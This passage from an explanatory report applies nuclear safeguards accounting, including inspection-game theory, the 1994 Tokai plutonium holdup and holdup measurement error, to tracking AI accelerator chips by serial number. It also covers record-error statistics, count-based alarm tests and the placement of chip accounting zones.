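False alarms hurt both sides, so one side's loss is no longer the other's gain. The false alarm probability also becomes a strategic choice. A model by Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, included in Avenhaus and Krieger's book, has two periods and one inspection, which the operator can't observe in time to react. In one numerical example, the operator gains 4 units from an undetected violation, loses 10 if a violation is detected and loses 3 from a false alarm. A violation shifts the inspector's measurement by 1.5 standard deviations.

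With a false alarm probability of 5 percent, an inspection in the right period detects the violation only 44 percent of the time, so the operator still expects to gain from it. In the model, the inspector has to accept a false alarm probability of about 11 percent to deter the operator, which raises the detection probability to about 61 percent. Once the operator is deterred, a higher rate would only cause more false alarms. If the gain from the violation were 12 units instead of 4, no false alarm probability would be enough to deter the operator. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the conventional 5 percent can be too low to deter a violation.

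An inspector can also gain by announcing the strategy. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) argues that this kind of leadership applies naturally to inspections. Catching a violator is a bad outcome for an inspectorate too, since it means deterrence has failed. Suppose it is half as bad as missing a violation. In the two-period game, von Stengel's formulas then give the inspector an expected loss of 2/3 without an announcement. The loss falls to 1/3 if the inspector publicly commits to inspecting in period 1 with probability 1/3, using a random device that the operator can verify.

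The operator expects the same profit whether or not it commits a violation in period 1, but the inspector could make honesty strictly better by slightly raising the probability of inspecting in that period. The operator therefore stays honest until the inspection is used up. The inspector's commitment to this probability has to be binding, because an inspector who expects honesty in period 1 would prefer to save the inspection.

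### A diverter who doesn't calculate

The sum test's guarantee holds even if the diverter is irrational and knows nothing about the test. In the example with two equal periods, the inspector detects a loss of 16 kg 88 percent of the time, whether the diverter has studied the test or picked the dates at random. Only the claim that no other test is better assumes a well-informed diverter. If the inspector thinks an abrupt loss and an even split are equally likely, testing the two differences separately detects the loss about 87 percent of the time on average, practically the same as the sum test. If an abrupt loss is more likely than an even split, separate tests are better.

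It is safer to assume that the diverter knows the test. A state that diverts material from its own plant has access to the operator's error figures, and the IAEA publishes its usual alarm limits. A dishonest employee may know neither, but can take an equal amount in every period without calculating anything, which is close to the worst case at a plant like the Karlsruhe model.

The assumption that the diverter cares only about the balance test is more doubtful. A government in a hurry to build a bomb won't want to spread its removals over a year. Each removal could also be caught on camera or noticed by a colleague. If each had a 1 percent chance of discovery, 60 independent removals would carry a 45 percent risk. A diverter might therefore prefer fewer, larger removals, so there is good reason to test the transformed values alongside the sum, as Avenhaus and colleagues recommend.

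Deterrence depends on a government's rationality much more than detection does. The government must weigh the penalty against the gain, and nobody outside it knows how much it values a bomb or whether it believes the threat of punishment. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that in many applications such values can be estimated only very roughly or not at all. Their random schedule for the interim inspection keeps the expected detection time at or below five and a half months for any operator who plans in advance, but they can't say whether that is short enough to deter a particular government.

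## What if material is there but unmeasured?

The tests described so far assume that the operator has measured the physical inventory, but operators can only estimate most holdup, the material that collects inside equipment. In the best-known case, about 70 kg of plutonium had collected by 1994 at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, Japan, the fuel plant in Lyman's complaint about unresolved anomalies.

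### Seventy kilograms in the glove boxes

The state-funded Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC) built the plant to make mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. According to *Achievement of safeguards development at the plutonium fuel production facility*, the fuel was for two fast reactors, Monju and Joyo. News reports often confused the plant with the nearby reprocessing plant, which had a separate shortfall of 206 kg. For example, WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) said the 70 kg was in the reprocessing plant.

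Technicians handled the powder in 17 glove boxes, which are closed chambers with built-in gloves. The designers expected about 1.5 kg of plutonium to stick in each box, or roughly 25 kg in all. The plant began operating in October 1988, and an inspection in 1990 found about 20 kg of holdup, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*. By May 1994, three of the boxes held about 43 kg and the other 14 held about 30 kg. These figures add up to 73 kg, not 70, but the measurements weren't precise enough for the difference to matter.

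Some buildup is normal. *Learning to Live with Holdup* (Pillay and Picard, 1986) describes how material collects in cracks, pores and places with poor circulation, and how static electricity makes powder cling to surfaces. In a new plant, holdup almost always grows at first because the clean surfaces get their first coating. PNC cleaned the boxes twice a year, but plutonium accumulated faster than workers removed it.

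### Measuring plutonium through a wall

PNC and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States developed a system to measure the holdup in glove boxes without opening them. *Holdup Counters for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (Abedin-Zadeh, Miller and colleagues, 1990) describes two slabs of neutron detectors, one on each side of a glove box. A lifter moves the slabs to cover the whole box.

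Some plutonium isotopes, mainly plutonium-240, occasionally split on their own and emit several neutrons at once. The detectors count coincidences (neutrons that arrive almost together), which excludes most of the background. To calibrate the system, the operator measures the box with and without a known amount of plutonium added. Suppose the detectors register 400 coincidences a minute at first and 500 with 1 kg of plutonium added. Each kilogram then produces 100 coincidences a minute, so the box already contained about 4 kg.

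This works only if the holdup gives the same signal per kilogram as the sample. If the powder has settled closer to the detectors than the sample was, the result will be too high. Neutrons from neighboring boxes can also raise it.

In *Portable Gamma-Ray Holdup and Attributes Measurements of High- and Variable-Burnup Plutonium* (1991), Wenz, Russo and colleagues checked the neutron results with gamma-ray detectors. Steel weakens gamma rays, so the team had to estimate by eye how much steel was in the way. They assumed 3, 6 or 10 mm for each box, and the 10 mm correction doubled the result. On average, the gamma-ray figures were 17 percent higher than the neutron figures, and the ratio varied by 28 percent from box to box. Wenz and colleagues considered this good agreement for such a rough method and put the neutron system's error at about 10 percent. But 17 percent of 70 kg is 12 kg, so this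 cross-check could not have shown whether a significant quantity was missing.

Pillay and Picard wrote that operators could measure holdup in most equipment to within 10 percent at best, and in many cases only to within 20 to 50 percent. In controlled experiments with uranium, careful calibration and radioactive tracers brought the measurements within 3 to 15 percent of the amount recovered in a cleanout.

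### Missing or merely stuck?

The fullest account of the dispute comes from critics of the IAEA. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the agency wanted PNC to cut open the glove boxes, take out the plutonium and analyze it chemically, but PNC resisted. On 9 May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the matter public. It called for the plant to shut down until PNC had cleaned out the plutonium and determined the exact amount.

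Japanese officials replied that the plutonium was not missing, because the detectors showed it was in the boxes. A PNC spokesman, quoted by WISE, said, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line." Jinzaburo Takagi, a physicist and prominent Japanese critic of nuclear power, also doubted that anyone had diverted it, but warned that other countries might suspect Japan if the IAEA could not locate it exactly.

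North Korea, which was in a dispute with the IAEA over its own plutonium, accused the agency of a double standard. The IAEA circulated North Korea's statement as *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). The statement wrongly claimed that inspectors had known nothing about the holdup; an IAEA employee had co-written the 1990 paper on the detectors. Officials had kept the buildup from the public, and admitted to The Christian Science Monitor that they had not thought it suitable for an announcement.

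The IAEA responded with a press release on 25 May. According to the British government's summary in Hansard (1994), the agency said the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing or unaccounted for. The dispute was partly about bookkeeping, because the inventory difference is close to zero if the estimated holdup counts as physical inventory and about 70 kg if only material that someone has taken out and measured counts. But a calculation with the one-period test shows that the agency's statement claimed more than the detectors could support.

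Kuperman and colleagues put the holdup at 69 kg and its measurement uncertainty at about 15 percent, compared with an official uncertainty of 10 percent. In the table, each percentage is taken as one standard deviation, all boxes are assumed to share the same error, and every other error in the balance is left out. The false alarm probability is 5 percent.

| Error of the holdup measurement | Sigma (kg) | Chance of catching 8 kg | Loss caught 95% of the time (kg) |
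| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 10.4 | 19% | 34 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 31% | 23 |
| 3.5% | 2.4 | 95% | 8 |

If each box had an independent error of 15 percent, the errors would partly cancel and sigma would be only about 4 kg. But Lyman attributes the uncertainty to biases, and the boxes shared a measurement method, so much of the error was probably common to all of them. Detecting a missing 8 kg with the usual confidence would have required an error of about 3.5 percent, far smaller than anyone could achieve through the wall of a glove box.

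None of this is evidence that anyone took plutonium. Powder sticking to equipment is an ordinary explanation. The detectors found most of the 70 kg but couldn't distinguish 70 kg from 62 kg.

### Why testing the series doesn't help

A longer series of balances won't reveal a loss if the error in the holdup estimate hides it in every period.

In a hypothetical plant, 12 kg of plutonium a year enters the process and doesn't come out as product. Of this, 10 kg sticks to the equipment (the holdup) and a diverter takes 2 kg. The holdup detectors read 20 percent too high, and all other measurements are exact.

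| End of year | Actual holdup (kg) | Taken so far (kg) | Measured holdup (kg) | Inventory difference for the year (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 48 | 0 |

After four years a significant quantity is gone, and every inventory difference is zero. CuMUF, Page's test and GEMUF would all be applied to a series of zeros. The theft hid an apparent gain of 2 kg a year, which might otherwise have led someone to recalibrate the detectors. Monthly balances would not help either, because the same detectors would make the same error every month.

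If the holdup then levels off at 40 kg, the operator will keep measuring 48 kg and the false 8 kg will stay on the books indefinitely. The bias in the opening stock cancels the bias in the closing stock, so later balances look normal. This is why Pillay and Picard say that changes in holdup affect inventory differences more than the amount of holdup does. If each measurement had a new, independent error of 10 percent instead, the difference between two measurements of 70 kg would have a standard deviation of 9.9 kg.

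In the example, a cleanout in the fifth year would recover 40 kg instead of 48, and the missing 8 kg would then appear in the balance. A new calibration could also reveal the bias if its reference better represented the actual deposits.

Underestimating the material left in a plant is also dangerous, because once the operator has written off the rest, someone can remove it without creating a new difference in the accounts. When the fuel plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator expected about 8 kg of plutonium in the glove boxes. Kuperman and colleagues report that the cleanup had recovered 22 kg by October 2009, and that the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. They describe this as an underestimate of almost five significant quantities, but the gap between 8 and 39 kg is a little under four.

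### Cleanout and new glove boxes

After the disclosure, PNC agreed to stop production, recover the plutonium and replace the glove boxes with ones designed to trap less powder. In November 1996, after spending $100 million, it announced that less than 10 kg remained. Kuperman and colleagues call this only a partial resolution, because 10 kg is still more than one significant quantity. They also note that it took more than two years, whereas the IAEA aims to detect such a loss within a month.

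In June 1996 PNC also introduced an improved neutron system, which was less sensitive to where in a box the powder had settled and to neutrons from neighboring boxes. It met its target of an error below 10 percent. But removing the plutonium helped more than improving the detectors. At an error of 10 percent, 70 kg of holdup contributes 7 kg to sigma, while 10 kg would contribute only 1.5 kg even at the old system's 15 percent. The remaining plutonium was thus no longer much of an obstacle to detecting a loss of 8 kg if it was in the boxes and measured, but the critics' objection stands if PNC could not locate it.

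Tokai had a similar problem with scrap from fuel production. According to press reports, the scrap contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. The measurement error for heavily contaminated scrap was 10 to 50 percent. Even with a 10 percent error, sigma for 150 kg is 15 kg, so a loss would have to be about 49 kg to have a 95 percent chance of being detected. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year program in which PNC would make the scrap more uniform, so that a laboratory sample would represent it.

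Old holdup was still appearing in Japan's accounts for 2004. *Data*, from the Japanese Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), lists an unexplained gain of 11.8 kg of plutonium in fuel fabrication. Most of it had been stuck in glove boxes for years and was added to the accounts once suitable instruments were available. The text describes the amount as less than one significant quantity, but the table contradicts this.

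### Chips that nobody has scanned

Some accelerators will always be outside running servers, where they can go unmeasured like nuclear material stuck to pipes. Software can read the serial number of an accelerator in a running server over the network, but someone has to go and scan one that is in a box. The following comparison is hypothetical and assumes that each finished unit has a unique serial number.

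| Where the chips are | Is a count possible? | What makes it costly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packaging and test | Yes, if the factory tracks each piece of silicon | Inspectors must also count rejects, and manufacturers guard their failure rates |
| In transit | Yes, at departure and arrival | A count on the way means stopping shipments and opening sealed cartons |
| Spares stores | Yes | Stocks are small and spread over many sites |
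| Repair | Yes, at the workshop | Contractors may be abroad, and technicians take boards apart or replace labels |
| Retired, awaiting destruction | Yes, until the shredder | Staff have to sort mixed pallets of equipment that has little value to the owner |

An operator might avoid these costs by estimating instead. Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators on its books and its software finds 9,600 in servers. The company records the other 400 as "spares, repair and transit" without checking. The inventory difference is then zero, even if someone has stolen 50 of the 400. If the company does this every quarter, the error persists, like the bias in the holdup example, and no test on the series can find it.

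Unmeasured chips are much easier to deal with than the holdup at Tokai. If scanning takes five minutes per unit, 400 units take about 33 hours of work, plus travel. The scan also gives a list of the 50 missing serial numbers rather than a total with a margin of error. Even before the scan, an inspector can ask when someone last saw each unit and start with a board that has supposedly been in repair for 18 months. An inspector can't trace a particular gram of plutonium in a glove box this way. Measuring a stock of finished chips therefore depends mostly on cost and access, while holdup has to be estimated until someone takes the equipment apart.

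Chip factories are closer to the plutonium case. A factory makes many chips at once on a silicon wafer, cuts them apart and discards those that fail. Suppose it processes 1,000 wafers with 60 chips each and reports that 80 percent work. It should then ship 48,000 chips. If the true figure is 82 percent, the accounts list another 1,200 working chips as rejects. An inspector who relies on the reported failure rate can't detect this, however many balances the factory closes. Individual test records would make these chips harder to hide, but the factory could falsify those too. The inspector would therefore also have to count the rejects and retest a sample of them before the factory destroys them.

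## What replaces measurement error when items have serial numbers?

For chips with serial numbers, record errors replace measurement error. As with measurement error, some kinds average out over a large stock and others don't. The error rates in the examples are assumptions, because no international chip registry is operating yet.

### How the records go wrong

Suppose that staff scan every chip on the premises and compare the result with the books. Even if nobody has taken anything, the two can disagree in several ways:

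| Record error | What the comparison shows | Random or shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed scan | A chip seems to be missing | Random, unless staff skip a whole rack |
| Mistyped serial number | One chip seems to be missing and an unknown one turns up | Mostly random |
| Second entry for the same chip under another number | A chip seems to be missing | Mostly random |
| Shipment posted after the count date | All its chips seem to be missing | Shared by the consignment |
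| Receipt posted after the count date | All its chips seem to be extra | Shared by the consignment |
| Confusion of units | Totals are wrong by a constant factor | Shared by all entries made in the same way |
| Estimated retirements | Too many or too few chips stay on the books | Shared by the whole stock |

Missed scans are the simplest case. If staff miss each of N chips independently with probability p, the number of false absences has a binomial distribution with mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). With 100,000 chips and a miss rate of 0.1 percent, the mean is 100 false absences and the standard deviation is about 10. With a million chips, the mean rises to 1,000, but the standard deviation rises only to about 32.

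Late posting acts like an error in measuring plutonium stock. If 400 chips leave on 30 March, staff count the stock on 31 March, and a clerk posts the shipment on 2 April, the inventory difference for the first quarter is 400 too high. The second quarter's is 400 too low, because the clerk subtracts chips that were already absent from the opening stock. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, so an inspector would know which chips might be in transit on the count date.

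Confusing units can cause much larger errors. A manufacturer may count dies (pieces of silicon) while a packaging company counts finished packages, a repair shop counts boards, and a data center counts servers. If a server holds eight accelerators and a clerk enters 50 new servers as 50 accelerators, the books will be 350 accelerators short. If each package contains two dies, a factory that reports dies and a customer that reports packages will disagree by a factor of two, even if both count carefully.

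### Comparing two lists

A set of serial numbers contains more information than a total. Suppose the books list chips A17, A18, A19 and A20, and staff find A17, A18, A20 and B62. Both totals are four, so the inventory difference is zero. But A19 is missing, and nobody expected B62. In general:

**Inventory difference = number of missing serials − number of unexpected serials**

Suppose record errors in the stock of 100,000 chips cause an average of 100 false absences and 100 false extras. If both numbers follow independent Poisson distributions (the usual model for counts of rare events), each has a variance of 100. The inventory difference then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. A difference of 3 would look excellent, even with about 200 discrepancies to trace.

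The figure of 14 depends on how the errors arise. A mistyped serial creates both an absence and an extra. If every error were like this, the inventory difference would always be zero, again despite 200 discrepancies. Software can match many of these pairs automatically, for example when two digits have been swapped.

A thief who replaces 50 accelerators with 50 unregistered ones doesn't change the total, but adds 50 serials to the list of missing items and 50 to the list of unexpected ones. Unexpected serials may also belong to chips that somebody bought without declaring them. If one party lists servers and the other lists accelerators, almost no serials will match, so the difference in units will be obvious.

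The lists are useful mainly because staff can investigate each entry. The table shows the smallest theft that an inspector would detect with at least 95 percent probability, at a false alarm probability of about 5 percent or less. The last row assumes that staff can explain 98 percent of the false absences, which leaves two unexplained on average, and that they never explain away a real theft.

| What the inspector tests | Expected without a theft | Signal at | Theft caught 95% of the time |
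| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory difference | 0 | 24 | 47 chips |
| Number of missing serials | 100 | 118 | 34 chips |
| Missing serials that nobody can explain | 2 | 6 | 6 chips |

At half an hour each, tracing 200 discrepancies would take 100 hours. This is little work compared with anything an operator can do to reduce sigma at a plutonium plant. But the assumption about theft is strong. If an inspector accepts "in repair" as an explanation without seeing the chip, a thief can use it too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips themselves and install cameras, so that they don't have to rely on the operator's scan.

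### Errors that come by the rack

The standard deviation of 10 for the number of missing serials assumes that each error affects one chip. Suppose instead that staff scan racks of 72 accelerators through the management network, and that a faulty connection makes a whole rack disappear from the list. For the average to remain 100 missing chips, 100/72 = 1.39 racks have to drop out per count. If the number of racks follows a Poisson distribution, its standard deviation is √1.39 = 1.18 racks, which is about 85 chips. More generally, if errors come in groups of m chips and the average number of false absences is λ:

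**Standard deviation = √(mλ)**

An inspector who doesn't know about the grouping and sets the alarm threshold at 118 missing chips would get a false alarm whenever two or more racks dropped out. This happens in about 40 percent of counts, but the inspector believes the rate is below 5 percent. To bring it down to about 5 percent, the inspector would have to accept up to 216 missing chips, or three full racks, without raising an alarm.

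Grouped errors are easier to deal with when the list includes locations. If 72 missing serials all belong in the same rack, one visit to that rack resolves all of them. The inspector can then count incidents instead of chips, which restores most of the lost precision. But the theft of a whole rack also counts as only one incident, so the largest incidents need a visit regardless of the test result.

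### Retired chips

Accelerators wear out, and owners scrap them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Not every interruption removes a server for good, because a faulty server may return to work after a restart or a repair.

Suppose a company writes off 5 percent of its 100,000 chips each year on the basis of an estimated rate, without recording which chips it scrapped. The books fall by 5,000. If the true rate is known only to within one percentage point (taken as a standard deviation), the company could easily have scrapped 4,000 or 6,000. With N chips, an average retirement rate r and an uncertainty s in that rate:

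**Variance of retirements = N r(1 − r) + N²s²**

The term N r(1 − r) covers the chance failures of individual chips and contributes a standard deviation of 69 chips. The term N²s² contributes a standard deviation of 1,000 chips. This second term grows with the square of the stock, as the variance from a calibration bias does at a plutonium plant, because the same wrong rate applies to every chip. At a false alarm probability of 5 percent, a theft would have to reach about 3,300 chips for the balance to detect it 95 percent of the time. The uncertainty in the failure rate is therefore far worse than any of the clerical errors above. Comparing serial numbers doesn't help, because several thousand serials are missing and the company can say that those chips were all scrapped.

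The remedy is to require the company to hand over its dead chips. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken, defective and surplus chips count as functional until a treaty body has arranged certification of their destruction, and states may not destroy any without oversight. Someone then scans each dead chip and removes its serial number from the books, so retirements are counted with the same small errors as any other transfer. If a company loses 30 dead chips before handing them over, they stay on its account as missing.

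The United States has a comparable procedure for some of the weapons it supplies to Ukraine. The Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025) says that damaged launch units for Javelin anti-tank missiles go back to US contractors, who repair them or destroy their ability to function. Transferring or disposing of such items requires written permission from the State Department. Unlike a missile fired in combat, a dead accelerator can nearly always be handed over.

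### Tests for counts

The usual threshold for plutonium is a multiple of sigma and assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. This works poorly when the expected number of errors is small, because a count can't be negative or fractional and its distribution has a long upper tail. Suppose a store with 500 chips has a false absence rate of 0.1 percent, so an inspection produces 0.5 false absences on average. For a 5 percent false alarm probability, the normal formula gives a threshold of 0.5 + 1.645 × √0.5 = 1.66, so the inspector raises an alarm at two or more missing chips. The actual probability of a false alarm is 9 percent.

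The inspector can calculate it exactly instead. For a limit of c missing chips, the binomial model gives

**False alarm probability = Σ C(N, x) pˣ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ˣ, summed over x from c to N**

where C(N, x) is the number of ways to choose x chips out of N. When p is small, the Poisson formula is almost identical and needs only the average λ = Np:

**False alarm probability = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λˣ/x!, summed over x from 0 to c − 1**

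The inspector picks the smallest c for which the result is at most 5 percent:

| Expected false absences | Signal at | False alarm probability | Theft caught 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.4% | 3 chips |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 6 chips |
| 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 11 chips |
| 100 | 118 | 4.3% | 34 chips |

The alarm threshold must be a whole number of chips, so the false alarm probability changes in steps. In the store with 500 chips, the inspector can choose a false alarm probability of 9 percent or 1.4 percent, but nothing in between.

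If errors come in groups of varying size, neither formula is right. One remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter k for the additional spread:

**Variance = λ + λ²/k**

Suppose that the number of missing chips in past counts had a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,500, which is 25 times what the Poisson model predicts. Then k is about 4.2. The 5 percent threshold rises from 118 to about 194 missing chips, and a theft must involve about 160 chips to have a 95 percent chance of detection.

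This model has two weaknesses. Ten past counts would give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a relative standard deviation of almost 50 percent even for normally distributed data. And if somebody was already stealing chips during those counts, the inspector would treat the thefts as normal, so it is better to trace the discrepancies in past counts before using them as a baseline.

For slow thefts, the inspector can adapt Page's test to counts. Let λ₀ be the average number of newly missing chips per month that nobody can explain, and λ₁ the average that the inspector wants to detect. For a monthly count x, the log-likelihood ratio of λ₁ to λ₀ is x ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀). Dividing by ln(λ₁/λ₀) leaves x minus a constant, which is the allowance k in Page's test (not the k of the negative binomial):

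**k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)**

With λ₀ = 2 and λ₁ = 4, k is 2.89. Rounding k to 3 keeps the score a whole number, so anyone can do the test on paper. Monthly counts of 1, 4, 3, 5, 3 and 5 then give scores of 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5. If the test signals when the score reaches 5, it signals in the sixth month.

The table compares the running score with a limit on each month's count, for a thief who takes exactly two chips a month. The figures come from treating the score as a Markov chain and assuming that monthly errors are independent.

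| Test | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the thief | Chips taken by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal if one month's count reaches 7 | 18 years | 19 months | 38 |
| Poisson CUSUM, k = 3, signal at 5 | 16 years | 5.5 months | 11 |

The ordinary version of Page's test sets its thresholds for normally distributed values, so it would cause too many false alarms here. When the average count is 2, a count more than three standard deviations above the mean is over three times as likely as a normal distribution implies. The Poisson version also causes too many false alarms if errors come in groups, and in that case the inspector should again count incidents rather than chips.

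### How accurate are real records?

The assumed error rate of 0.1 percent may be too optimistic. The largest studies of errors in inventory records come from shops. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found 65 percent of them wrong. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) reports counts of about 24,000 products in 11 British supermarkets, which also found errors in about 65 percent of products. The median error was 4 units when the records were too low and 3 units when they were too high.

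These percentages aren't error rates per item. A shop's record covers all units of a product, so one missing tin out of 50 makes the record wrong. Shops also have customers who steal and misplace goods, and the goods usually don't carry individual serial numbers. The studies are more useful as evidence that errors are concentrated. In DeHoratius and Raman's data, as Rekik and colleagues report, the average error was five units per product, or 35 percent of the stock on the shelf. If errors affected single units independently and at the same rate for every product, an average error of only about one unit would be enough to make 65 percent of records wrong. DeHoratius and Raman also found that 26.4 percent of the variance in errors lay between product categories and only 2.7 percent between stores. If chips are similar, an inspector should estimate separate error rates for spares, repairs and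 running servers before looking at differences between sites.

Rekik and colleagues cite several studies in which radio tags reduced record errors substantially but did not eliminate them. They also cite a 1960 study of a US government supply facility, where the procedures for correcting discrepancies had themselves caused around 80 percent of the discrepancies. Correcting 200 entries after every count could therefore introduce new errors.

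Weapons that the United States and its allies have sent to Ukraine are more like chips, because US rules require an inventory by serial number for sensitive types such as Javelin and Stinger missiles. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) compared the US database with inventory reports and drew two random samples of serial numbers. The share of items overdue for an inventory fell from 60 percent in June 2023 to 12 percent in May 2024, largely because Ukrainian forces began sending quarterly reports. An overdue item may still be there, but nobody has confirmed it recently.

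Some serials in the Ukrainian reports were absent from the US database, and the database contained many items that nobody had inventoried since they arrived in 2022. Ukrainian forces had also listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended and later reported them as on hand. The equivalent in a chip registry would be accelerators that the owner had written off as dead but that still existed, which is a good argument for requiring owners to present dead chips as proof. Losses were also often posted late. About half of those in the report for early 2024 had happened before November 2023, some as early as February 2022.

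Record quality depended heavily on how an item had reached Ukraine. Of 141 sampled items that came directly from the US military, 137 were in the database within 45 days. Of 175 that came through other countries, 52 had no inventory data, and US staff had entered 50 only after the fact. The worst case was a batch of Stinger missiles and launcher grips that staff added to the database in September 2023. Eight months later, 99 percent of the batch had no inventory data, and the US office in the sending country believed it had never been shipped. One misunderstanding had thus produced a whole batch of false entries, and a Poisson model doesn't allow for errors grouped in this way.

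As of mid-2026, the US military had identified no credible evidence of illicit diversion in Ukraine, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026). Because the lists are incomplete, this is weaker evidence against theft than it would be if every serial number had been reconciled. War does not explain all such gaps. The Pentagon had records for only 69 percent of the specially monitored US weapons in Israel before the war in Gaza, and for 44 percent in November 2024, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025).

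Nuclear operators have also lost track of countable items. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes three power plants that reported missing spent fuel between 2000 and 2004. The report is based on event reports and a survey of the regulator's resident inspectors, so it documents how errors arise but can't give an error rate. In all three cases the missing fuel was single rods, or pieces of them, that workers had taken out of a fuel assembly. Assemblies are large bundles with serial numbers, but the rules didn't specifically require plants to track loose rods.

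At Millstone in Connecticut, workers reassembled a fuel bundle in 1974 without two damaged rods and put them in a separate container. The rods were on the records until 1980, then disappeared from the maps of the storage pool, and nobody noticed until November 2000. The operator never found them and concluded that it had probably sent them to a waste site in South Carolina by mistake. At Vermont Yankee, two missing pieces of a rod turned up three months later in another part of the pool, after a search and review that cost several million dollars. At Humboldt Bay in California, one record listed three pieces in the pool in 1968, but another implied that they had left with the rest of their assembly in 1969.

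All these plants had to take an annual inventory, but the regulations didn't define what it involved. Some operators checked the serial number of every assembly. One only counted pieces, another looked only at items that had moved since the previous audit, and at a third site the inventory was a review of paperwork. GAO also reports that one operator wasn't sure how many fragments were in two storage baskets.

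An accelerator removed from a server is the equivalent of a loose fuel rod. If the registry lists only servers, inspectors can find every listed serial number in place even though some servers are missing accelerators. Scher and colleagues would require serial numbers or other unique identifiers for the chips themselves, but only "where available". To detect the removal of single accelerators, an inspector needs a serial number for each one and a way to read it without relying on the label on the server's case.

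## Where should chip accounting zones and counting points lie?

Staff can check a list of serial numbers only against a particular place on a particular date. A chip regime therefore has to define the boundaries of each account, as nuclear safeguards do with material balance areas. The chip zones and figures below are hypothetical.

### How safeguards draw a balance area

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the size of a material balance area should depend on how accurately the operator can close its balance. If seals or cameras can show that no material leaves by another route, measuring effort can focus on a few key measurement points. The agreement also lets a state request a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, such as enrichment in a centrifuge hall. Inspectors then rely on what enters and leaves the area, so they need to learn less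 about the step itself.

A plant that turns low-enriched uranium into reactor fuel often has three areas. In this simplified layout, numbers mark where staff measure flows and letters mark where they measure stock.

| Area | Flow points | Inventory points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed store | 1: cylinders arriving; 2: cylinders leaving for the process | A: full cylinders |
| Process | 2: cylinders arriving; 3: finished fuel assemblies leaving; 4: measured waste leaving | B: powder; C: pellets; D: fuel rods; E: scrap |
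| Product store | 3: assemblies arriving; 5: assemblies leaving the plant | F: assemblies |

The two stores hold countable items, so nearly all the measurement error is in the process area. Suppose the plant handles 400 tonnes of uranium a year and the whole balance has an uncertainty of 0.3 percent, the IAEA's expected value for this type of plant. Sigma is then 1.2 tonnes. A full cylinder holds about 1.5 tonnes of uranium. If one disappeared from the feed store, a single balance for the whole plant would detect the loss about 35 percent of the time, at a false alarm probability of 5 percent. With a separate account for the feed store, counting the cylinders would reveal that one was missing.

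### From the wafer to the shredder

The same reasoning suggests separating the places where chips can be counted individually from those where their number still depends partly on yield. The table lists, in order, seven zones that an accelerator passes through.

| Zone | Unit counted | Record of a transfer | Who holds it | What is likely to go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wafer fab | Wafer, then die by its position | Lot record with a map of the good dies | Foundry, chip designer | Staff record good dies or whole wafers as scrap |
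| Packaging and test | Dies in, accelerators out | Final test log, packing list | Packager, chip designer | The packager overstates its failures |
| Server assembly | Accelerator, linked to its server | Build list with serial numbers | Server maker, customer | Technicians swap a board during testing and don't update the list |
| Distributor | Accelerator, even inside a sealed server | Invoice, packing list, customs declaration | Seller, buyer, customs | The named buyer resells to somebody else |
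| Data center | Accelerator | Dock receipt, removal ticket | Site operator, chip owner | Owner and operator each assume the other keeps the list |
| Repair | Accelerator | Return authorization | Repair shop, chip owner | The replacement has a new serial number that nobody enters |
| Destruction | Accelerator | Destruction certificate | Recycler, chip owner | Somebody signs the certificate but keeps the chip |

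Only the first two zones resemble the process area of a fuel plant. In the other five, the unit of account is always the accelerator, whatever box it travels in. This rule also helps with repairs, because a manufacturer often sends back a different accelerator from the one it received. The books should show one accelerator leaving permanently and another arriving. If a clerk just edits the serial number of the old entry, the broken accelerator will no longer appear in any account.

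A data center needs both flow and inventory counting points. The flow points are the receiving dock, the desk that sends equipment out for repair and the cage for scrapped equipment. The inventory points are the racks and the spares store.

Data center zones could be drawn by site or by owner. One company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent them. Zones drawn by site are easier to inspect, because inspectors visit sites, and the register can list the owner separately. If zones were drawn by owner, selling a running server would count as a transfer even though nothing had moved, and one company's zone could be spread across shelves in 40 buildings.

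### Where a chip gets its identity

A factory could start tracking chips at several points between the blank wafer and the finished server. Starting early means tracking a lot of silicon that will never work. If nobody registers accelerators until they are in servers, a packager can sell loose ones that were never in any account.

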